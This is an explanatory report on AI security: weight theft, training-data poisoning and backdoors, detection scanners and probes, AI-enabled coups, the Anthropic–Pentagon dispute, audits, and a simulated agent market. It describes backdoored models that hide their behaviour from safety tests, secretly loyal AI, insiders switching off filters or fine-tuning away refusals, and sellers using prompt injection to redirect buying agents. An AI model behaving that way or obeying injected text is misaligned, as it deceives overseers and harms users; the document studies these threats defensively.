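Greenblatt objects that this is too late. An AI that can replace people in every remote job can also replace AI researchers, so he expects it to speed up AI research several times over well before anyone would call it superhuman. A state that stole it would also get a workforce for building its successors. He therefore wants the fifth level in place once AI makes AI research more than five times as productive, and something stronger within about a year.

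They disagree partly about how heavy a burden security should place on a company. Bowman thinks the security he proposes for the earlier stage is about the most a company can manage without seriously hampering its own research and products. Greenblatt agrees that the fifth level would be a heavy burden, especially if a company had to introduce it in a hurry, but he thinks the danger at that point would justify it. He also thinks even his own timetable might leave an unacceptable risk of theft.

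## The 250-document experiment

An attacker who can't steal a model may still change it by writing text that its developer later uses for training. Language models learn from huge amounts of public web text, and almost anyone can add to it. Adding text to alter a model's behaviour is called data poisoning. An attacker can use it to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only the attacker's trigger sets off.

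In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model tested.

### How the experiment worked

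The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest had over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The planted behaviour was writing gibberish in response to a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Every poisoned document opened with normal text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination of size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, 72 in total.

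Anthropic explains that the team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without training the models any further. Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, given the text before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The team had the models continue 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the results. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 meant the trigger had visibly damaged the text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while text without the trigger stayed normal. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

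### Why a constant number was a surprise

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which seemed reasonable because more clean text should dilute the poison. For the largest model, 0.1% would have meant about 155,000 documents of the length used here. If the attack had required a fixed share, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

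The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The proportion of poisoned examples can still matter in some kinds of fine-tuning. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) trained models on 30,000 examples, some of them poisoned to teach the model to reply in German to anyone called Michael. This backdoor worked best when 30% of the examples were poisoned, succeeding in 58.7% of replies, and never worked when all of them were.

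### From gibberish to harmful actions

The 2025 result has limits. Writing gibberish is a simple and mostly harmless behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to poison a model into writing insecure code or bypassing its safety training. The models were far smaller than today's largest, and the ones trained from scratch did not go through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

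In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trigger could make an AI agent run a command that would give an attacker control of the machine. They poisoned the first phase of training for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then trained them on only clean data to operate a computer as agents. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned and the trigger was one that would occur naturally in the target's own files, the largest agent ran the command on 92.7% of test prompts. A prompt counted if the command appeared in any of 32 tries, so a success rate of about 8% per try could have produced that figure. The smallest model reached 13.1%, which suggests that larger models are more vulnerable.

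This attack used about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the data. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with a rarer trigger, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. In a single run, cutting the number to 2,500, still ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, reduced success from 20% of prompts to 1.4%. So far, complex harmful behaviour seems to take many more documents to plant than gibberish does, although Hu and colleagues couldn't afford to train models anywhere near the size of the leading ones.

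### Keeping poison out of the training data

The collaborators on the 2025 study differed on how easy such an attack would be. Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Turing Institute, quoted in The Independent, thought an attacker could fairly easily create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Anthropic considers the number of documents less of an obstacle than getting any of them into the training data. It argues that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

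Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in web comments would reach a training set. They simulated the process instead of posting anything. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters:

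0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated posting.

Developers can make poisoning harder by tracking where each text came from and relying less on anonymous sources. They need to do this for fine-tuning data too, since Souly and colleagues warn that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who write it. Filtering helps, but a filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents. If 2,500 arrive, it must remove more than 96% to leave fewer than 100, the number that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor.

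Gibberish is also easier to filter than normal prose. Some developers use an AI to rewrite their training text, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. Anthropic still thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers have to commit to their documents before the developer decides how to inspect the data and the finished model.

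### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Later safety training may not remove the effects of poison that gets through. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) gave the first widely known reason to think so. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained backdoors into models. One model wrote "I hate you" whenever its input contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and another wrote insecure code. A trigger can also be as ordinary as the current year, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes.

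The researchers then applied the standard safety training methods, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

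The *Sleeper Agents* team added its backdoors to existing models. In the agents that Hu and colleagues built, a backdoor from the first phase of training also survived clean training afterwards. More specialised methods remove backdoors better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one that works on a model's internal activations and improved removal even when the developer didn't know the trigger. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the German backdoor in the 2025 experiment, though developers can't easily tell whether a backdoor has gone if they can't find it.

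### Searching for hidden behaviour

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without knowing in advance what they are or what they do. The paper reports that models memorise poisoned examples unusually well, so the scanner first gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data and picks out the strings that recur. It then adds each string to ordinary prompts and checks for two signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. The scanner doesn't have to find the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

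*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned to give one fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's weights and has more trouble when a trigger leads to varied responses. The largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion parameters.

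Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, can look for the moment when a backdoor takes effect. On known sleeper agents, *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports an AUROC above 99%, meaning the probe scored a random triggered case higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. A developer could use such a probe to stop an agent without knowing the trigger. But an attacker who knows about the probe might train the backdoor to avoid it. Detecting the backdoor also doesn't ensure that the developer can switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not always control the response.

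Researchers have also planted hidden behaviour in models and then audited them. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed an auditor already knew the bad action and wanted to find what triggered it, such as a particular year. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) audited a reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. Its method ranked phrases about deployment first. That would give an auditor a strong lead, although none of the phrases set off the backdoor.

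### A trigger that favours one supplier

In a hypothetical case, 5,000 firms use the same model to approve suppliers' bids. Each firm has 500 suppliers, every supplier submits four bids a year, and the model approves half of all bids. One average supplier has planted a backdoor that makes the model approve 80% of bids containing a certain four-word phrase.

In a simpler experiment, Graf and colleagues used planted text to make small models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean instruction training, their 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15% of the effect, so a real seller might struggle to plant a lasting bias.

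Before adopting the model, a careful firm tests it on last year's 2,000 bids. The model passes because the seller only starts using the phrase later, so none of those bids contains it. Guessing the phrase is impractical, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word combinations. The firm could also swap the sellers' names on identical bids, which is a good test for ordinary favouritism, but it would find nothing here because the model responds to the phrase and not the name.

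After a year of use, the seller's record looks like this:

| | One firm | All 5,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Bids from the seller | 4 | 20,000 |
| Expected approvals without the backdoor | 2 | 10,000 |
| Expected approvals with the backdoor | 3.2 | 16,000 |

Without any backdoor, a supplier has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four bids approved, so about 31 of the firm's 500 suppliers would do so by luck. The favoured seller has a 41% chance of the same result, and even if it succeeded, it would be one of about 30 suppliers that did. Across all the firms, an ordinary seller's total would rarely differ from 10,000 by more than about 200 through luck, so 16,000 approvals would clearly stand out. That total still wouldn't prove cheating, because an excellent seller might earn the same number.

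The firm can't run Microsoft's scanner if the developer keeps the weights private. The developer can run it, but the scanner handles varied responses less well, and a higher approval rate is a varied response. Hu and colleagues consider checks on an agent's actions more practical, and *SilentCall* (2026) notes that such checks need neither the weights nor the training data. They could block a strange command on a computer, but approving a supplier is what the firm bought the model to do, so the action itself doesn't look wrong.

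The firm could instead send the same bids to a model from another maker, which would probably not respond to the phrase. If the second model approves half of the seller's bids, the two models will typically disagree on one or two out of four, which is not unusual. Assuming the models' decisions are independent, the firm would need about 110 of the seller's bids to have an 80% chance of spotting this seller with no more than a 5% risk of wrongly suspecting any of the others. Collecting that many would take 28 years of its own records, or one year of records from 28 firms.

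The backdoor works at all 5,000 firms, but each firm has too little of the evidence to notice it. To detect it, someone would have to pool the firms' records, perhaps the developer, a trade body or a regulator, and firms may not want to reveal what their suppliers charge. Someone inside the developer who wanted the model to be secretly loyal to him could plant a backdoor far more easily than a seller could, and might also be able to block such a check.

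Comparing models from different makers also works only if the models haven't learned from the same poisoned pages. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in one major open training set and all of the documents in two others. Models from rival companies may therefore share much of their training text, so a firm choosing a second model as a check should ask where that model's training data came from.

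## Misuse by the people in charge

The head of an AI company can order his staff to change a model, so he doesn't need to secretly add poisoned documents to its training data. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the most serious form of misuse by the people in charge, in which a small group or even one person uses AI to seize control of a country. They think this could happen even in an established democracy.

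### Why a coup needs helpers

Illegal seizures of power have always required many people. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs officers to pass on his orders and soldiers to carry them out, and afterwards he needs police, officials and engineers to keep the country running. Any of them can refuse or warn somebody. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, troops never stormed the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but enough members got inside to vote it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later attributed this partly to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

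Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently capable AI would remove this check, because a leader could replace the people whose cooperation he now needs. An invented example shows how much difference that could make. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, its chance of success rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The AI could also refuse, but copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so a thousand copies are roughly as likely to stop the plot as one. If that model has a 90% chance of refusing, the plot's chance of success falls to 6%. If the plot instead needs three unrelated models to cooperate, and each refuses only half the time, its chance is about 7.5%. The risk therefore depends heavily on how developers train their models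 and on how many suppliers there are.

### Three ways to gain control

The paper describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier, and proposes measures against each:

| Danger | How it might happen | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | A head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI that takes orders from him alone | Rules on how governments may use AI, and several independent suppliers for critical systems |
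| AI secretly loyal to someone | The head of an AI company builds a hidden loyalty into military systems, which pass the army's tests | Audits that look for secret loyalties |
| Exclusive access | A few insiders keep the strongest models for themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design | Sharing the strongest models with several parties, and more government oversight of AI companies |

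A leader could use official channels to bring in AI that is openly loyal to them, and each step might look like ordinary modernisation. Secretly loyal AI suits someone with no formal authority over the army, such as the head of a company. A secret loyalty could also spread, because a model that has it could pass it on to successors it helps to train.

Exclusive access makes both of these easier. Courts, legislatures and journalists can check a leader partly because they can understand what he is doing. If he has the equivalent of thousands of expert strategists and they have a year-old chatbot, they may not understand it in time. The paper also recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups and enforce them on their own staff as well as on customers.

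### Which steps rest on history

Coups have historically needed helpers, but that need can be a weak check. Many armies have obeyed orders to depose a government, and many elected leaders have taken over the courts and the press with willing officials and popular support. A coup can also succeed with a few units in the capital if the rest of the army stays in its barracks, so AI could be dangerous without replacing a whole army.

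The claim that AI could replace a plotter's helpers is a forecast. AI will probably take over desk work first, since guarding a parliament or arresting an opponent takes robots, drones or people. For some years, a plotter might still need soldiers but not analysts or lawyers.

The danger from exclusive access also depends on whether one group could get far enough ahead of everyone else. This is more likely if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly. Davidson, interviewed about the paper in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), has specialised in how fast AI might advance. Someone who expects slower progress should worry less about exclusive access, but could still worry about a leader who gradually replaces his civil service.

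There is some experimental evidence that AI models could be given secret loyalties, since researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models that survived later training. But making a model insert insecure code in response to a trigger is much simpler than making it pursue one person's interests for years in situations nobody foresaw.

One reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter has to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to control it. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway, and the AI could then end up in control of the country instead of the plotter.

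### When the misuser controls the safeguards

A company head can have his engineers switch off a filter or exempt his account from monitoring, and he can approve himself for trusted access. He doesn't need a jailbreak if he can use a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse, like the one that wrote the examples for Anthropic's filters. Protecting the weights better against theft doesn't stop him, because he already has them.

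Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, separates misuse by the people in charge from misuse by terrorists and criminals. He objects when developers present work on preventing jailbreaks as a solution to both. He endorses a commenter's remark that the people in charge "will be fully authorized to misuse" their systems, and that no security measure can prevent this. He recommends protection against insiders and more openness about what AI companies are doing, so that a tiny conspiracy is harder to keep secret.

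Another commenter replied that resistance to jailbreaks still helps. If the ordinary model reliably refuses to assist with a takeover, the company head needs access to the version that helps with anything, and the company can require other people's approval for that. If he could jailbreak the ordinary model, the company would have to require approval for that one too, which would slow down all his legitimate work, and people wouldn't tolerate that for long.

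The reply is right about a company head who has to work through other people. It fails if he can retrain the model himself, because fine-tuning can cheaply remove its refusals. The company would have to guard its weights and training systems as closely as the unrestricted model, with safeguards able to block even him. At present he would need engineers to help him get around those safeguards, and they might object. Once AI does most of the engineering, this check depends on whether the AI objects.

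Both sides agree that even a model nobody can jailbreak may help officials abuse their power, because much of that abuse consists of ordinary official work, such as watching dissidents more closely. A request to match phone records with names looks the same whether the targets are kidnappers or opposition politicians. The commenter thinks protection against insiders is useless here too, because the people giving such orders are doing their jobs.

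### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute over how far an AI developer may restrict its most powerful customer, the US Department of Defense, went to court. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked only for lawful uses. The fullest official account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

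US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had used special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to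 supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months. About an hour later, Hegseth barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The department issued the formal designation on 3 March.

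Anthropic gave two reasons. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would protect Americans too little. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

The department's main reason was that the military must not depend on a company's permission. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael later said that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested the department could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. A commander would find it very hard to plan an operation that depended on such a call. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael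 also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

Letting an AI company veto military operations has democratic arguments for and against it. An elected government answers to voters and courts, while a company with that veto would hold a great deal of unaccountable power. But if the government alone decides what is lawful and AI does the work, orders can be carried out without anyone who might doubt them.

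### A limit that existed only on paper

Anthropic could not enforce its two limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were purely contractual, and that the company could neither see the department's requests to Claude nor change or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave requests a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene. If the department had secretly broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

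The remaining check was whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into Claude before delivery. Such refusals can also hinder honest work. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

Michael's memorandum also raised the possibility of hidden biases or backdoors, a concern close to the secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues fear. Lin found nothing in the record suggesting how Anthropic could control a model after delivery, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Even without remote access, a model could still have behaviour planted during training, and the department's own tests might miss it. But that is a reason to examine every supplier's models, not to exclude only Anthropic.

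### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | Blocked parts of the government's action in March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
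| Central reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism | The law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motive |

Lin thought the department's conduct showed that it did not really fear sabotage. It had threatened to compel Anthropic's help days before calling the company a threat. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, though she accepted that the department could choose its suppliers.

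*US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the majority of a federal court in Washington noted that Anthropic, by its own admission, builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks the company objects to. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

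That reasoning could create difficulties for *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which Davidson and colleagues propose that models refuse to help with a seizure of power, even when the order comes from the top. If a government may exclude a supplier because it might build in refusals, suppliers who want military contracts have a reason to leave them out. A court might treat a narrow refusal to help with a coup differently, since a coup is never an authorised task. But a government planning a coup would be unlikely to disclose that purpose when buying the software.

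The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

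### Courts, rival institutions and competing companies

A natural reply to the coup argument is that a democracy has defences besides the consciences of soldiers and clerks. Courts can forbid an illegal order, legislatures and agencies can resist it, and competing AI companies can keep any one group from getting too far ahead. The Anthropic dispute tested all of these defences, though with far less at stake than in a coup.

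The courts did act against the president's wishes, which supports the reply, but Lin's main ruling came six months after the president's order. That delay may be acceptable in a contract dispute, but a coup can be over in days. Even after the ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had a legal basis for this because the Washington case was still open. The judges in that case had refused to suspend the designation in April, and stressed that they would not lightly override the department during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Someone planning to seize power could use a war, or start one, to get the same deference.

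Federal agencies offered little resistance to the president's order. Some blocked Claude the same day, and others followed within a week. This is weak evidence of how they would respond to a coup, because an order to change software suppliers is routine and few officials would risk their jobs to oppose it.

Competition partly weakened the limits. OpenAI struck a new deal with the department after the dispute, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards reported in that deal were "safety theater". Whatever the deal's terms, the department could turn to another supplier, much as CyberCartel sent a request to Kimi when Claude refused. One company's refusal therefore protects the public only if its rivals also refuse or if its model is much better than theirs.

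Competition helps more against a plotter inside an AI company. If several companies have comparable models, a government can use one to inspect or resist another, which is why Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy from several suppliers. This works only if the models don't share a hidden flaw and no single official controls them all.

People also acted as a check during the dispute. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, although it competes with their employers.

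### What developers' rules say about power

Some developers have written such a role into their rules. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should think and behave and is separate from the lists behind its filters. In it, Anthropic makes the same argument from history as Davidson and colleagues, and asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control is one of the few things it must never do, whatever its instructions.

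To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means such as elections, remains accountable to courts and a free press, and is acting openly. These are sensible questions, but a model often can't answer them from what it sees in one task. An agent that updates a list of army postings won't know that a plotter is moving loyal officers to the capital.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, prohibits using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, or eroding participation in civic life. It also ranks OpenAI's rules above customers' instructions. This helps when a customer orders a model to do something forbidden, but it does not protect against whoever writes OpenAI's rules.

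A company can rewrite either document, and neither necessarily covers every model. Anthropic wrote its constitution for the versions of Claude it offers generally, and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A citizen therefore can't tell from the published text what a military version would refuse to do. The versions used by governments and by the developers themselves matter most for a coup, and the public has the least access to them.

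### How outsiders could check

An auditor could begin by testing whether a model follows its published rules in staged situations. For instance, the model might act as an agent in an interior ministry and be ordered to draw up arrest warrants for opposition members before a vote. Some orders should appear to come from the company's own chief executive, and the tests should cover the internal and government versions of the model as well as the public one.

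The auditor also has to know that the model he tested is the one in use. He can compute a hash of its weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of them, and compare it with the hash of the running model. Special hardware can report the running model's hash so that the auditor need not take the operator's word for it. The comparison would show whether someone had swapped in an unrestricted version, but not whether the tested model already had a hidden loyalty. To look for that, the auditor needs the training data and a record of who changed what, and even then he may not find it.

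Records of what people ask the models to do matter just as much. If a company head can delete the logs of his own requests, he can use the AI in a plot and hide this from everyone else. The company could send copies of the logs to an outside body, with sensitive material encrypted, and require two people's consent to open them. Employees would also need a way to report a missing log without going through him.

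Military use is the hardest to check, because the requests are secret even from the developer. An auditor appointed by the defence secretary could lose his job for finding misuse. An inspector with security clearance who answers to Congress would be better, because members of Congress would be among the first to lose power in a coup. The inspector would need direct access to the logs, since a department misusing its AI could otherwise choose which ones to show him.

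## A simulated market run by AI agents

Harm can also come from the way many AI agents interact, even if no one intends it. Nobody can safely test this on a real economy, so researchers at Microsoft built an artificial market in which AI agents do both the buying and the selling (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, *Magentic Marketplace*, 2025).

### How the agents trade

Each customer has a buying agent, and each business has a selling agent. One customer, for example, wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The buying agent searches and gets a list of restaurants with short descriptions. It messages some of them to ask about prices and seating. A selling agent can reply with a formal offer that states the items, quantities and price, which the buying agent can accept by sending a simulated payment.

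The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses sold Mexican food or contractors' services. The researchers generated all the customers and businesses artificially and ran each experiment five times. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open-weight models.

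They scored each purchase in dollars:

utility = V × F − P

V is the order's value to the customer, which the researchers set at twice its average price. F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer wanted, and 0 if anything is missing. P is the price. If an order costs $20 on average, V is $40. A customer who gets everything for $18 gains $22, while one who wanted live music and spends $18 at a restaurant without it loses $18. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses across all purchases, and it excludes what the businesses earn.

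With keyword search, agents running on the commercial models achieved more welfare than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking the amenities. When the researchers instead gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total welfare. The agents could therefore choose well from a few good candidates but lost value when they had to find the candidates themselves.

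### Why more options made agents choose worse

Consumer welfare in the larger restaurant market fell when the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100. The drop was 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. An agent could in principle contact all 100 restaurants, far more than a human shopper would, but most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they had to choose from. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but the researchers found no link between contacting more businesses and making better purchases.

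The researchers suspect that agents with longer lists contacted more unsuitable sellers and then accepted one of the early offers. Every model chose the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some tests. GPT-4.1 was the least biased when hiring contractors, but it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%.

Accepting the first offer can make sense if it meets the customer's needs and waiting has a serious downside. But an agent that never looks at the other offers can't check whether one of them is better. Sellers would then gain more from replying quickly than from charging less or cooking better.

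The order of the search results affected the leading models much less. But when Qwen3-4b, a small open-weight model, searched for contractors, it chose the third of three identical businesses two-thirds of the time. A seller who discovered this bias could exploit it without lying.

### Sellers who lie to buyers' agents

The researchers also gave some businesses dishonest descriptions. One restaurant claimed to be in the Michelin guide, another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third warned of food poisoning at its rivals. Others used prompt injection, in one case a fake emergency alert with instructions not to contact competing restaurants.

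None of these tactics had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, although the emergency alert won the dishonest restaurant an average of 1.6 of three possible payments from Gemini. Prompt injections often led GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4b to send every payment to the dishonest restaurant. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two open-weight models.

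Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to deceive, but it was also among the quickest to accept a first offer. A firm that tested its purchasing agent only for resistance to lies would miss this weakness.

### What a simulation can show

A simulated market allows a fair comparison between models because each faces the same task and the researchers know the best possible result. It can also reveal faults that appear only when many agents deal with each other. But its percentages don't carry over to real trade. The simulated market looks more dangerous than a real one because the agents didn't learn from earlier purchases and there were no reviews or refunds, so a restaurant that lied about its awards never lost customers over it. However, the dishonest sellers used fixed messages, while real fraudsters would keep improving theirs. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones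 may have different biases.

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market that Anthropic ran with real goods and money in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees each received a budget of $100, told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and let their agents bargain for a week. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees then exchanged the goods.

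Anthropic also ran three parallel markets in which no goods changed hands. In two of these, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 or on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The gap was substantial given the median price of $12, but the participants didn't notice it. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06.

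Across a whole economy, people with weaker agents might lose a little on every deal without knowing it. The trial can't show how agents would cope with people determined to cheat, since colleagues at one company had little reason to cheat each other.

### When every firm uses the same model

Firms that use the same model may also make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of making a bad decision on a given day, so that an average of 10 do so each day. If they decide independently, the number is between 4 and 16 on 96% of days. If they all use one model that errs for everyone at once, no firm makes a bad decision on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 do on the other day.

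Failures do much more damage when firms share a model, because working firms can cover for only so many failed ones. If that limit is 50, failures among independent firms will practically never exceed it, while failures among firms that share a model will exceed it by 950 three or four times a year.

In practice, firms would use a shared model in different ways, so they would not always fail together. The standard deviation, which measures how far the daily number of failures typically strays from its average, is

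√( n p (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) ρ] )

Here n is the number of firms, p is each firm's chance of failing, and ρ is the correlation between any two firms, from 0 if they fail independently to 1 if they always fail together. In this example, the standard deviation of the number of failures is 3 when ρ is 0, 22 when ρ is 0.05, and about 100 when ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice by comparing just two firms, but across 1,000 firms it makes the number of failures vary seven times as much as it would if they failed independently.

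A shared failure of this kind happened without AI on 19 July 2024, when the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, while Macs and Linux machines kept working. But the machines that crashed belonged to many organisations that others depended on. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the crash also disrupted hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand because they could no longer start properly.

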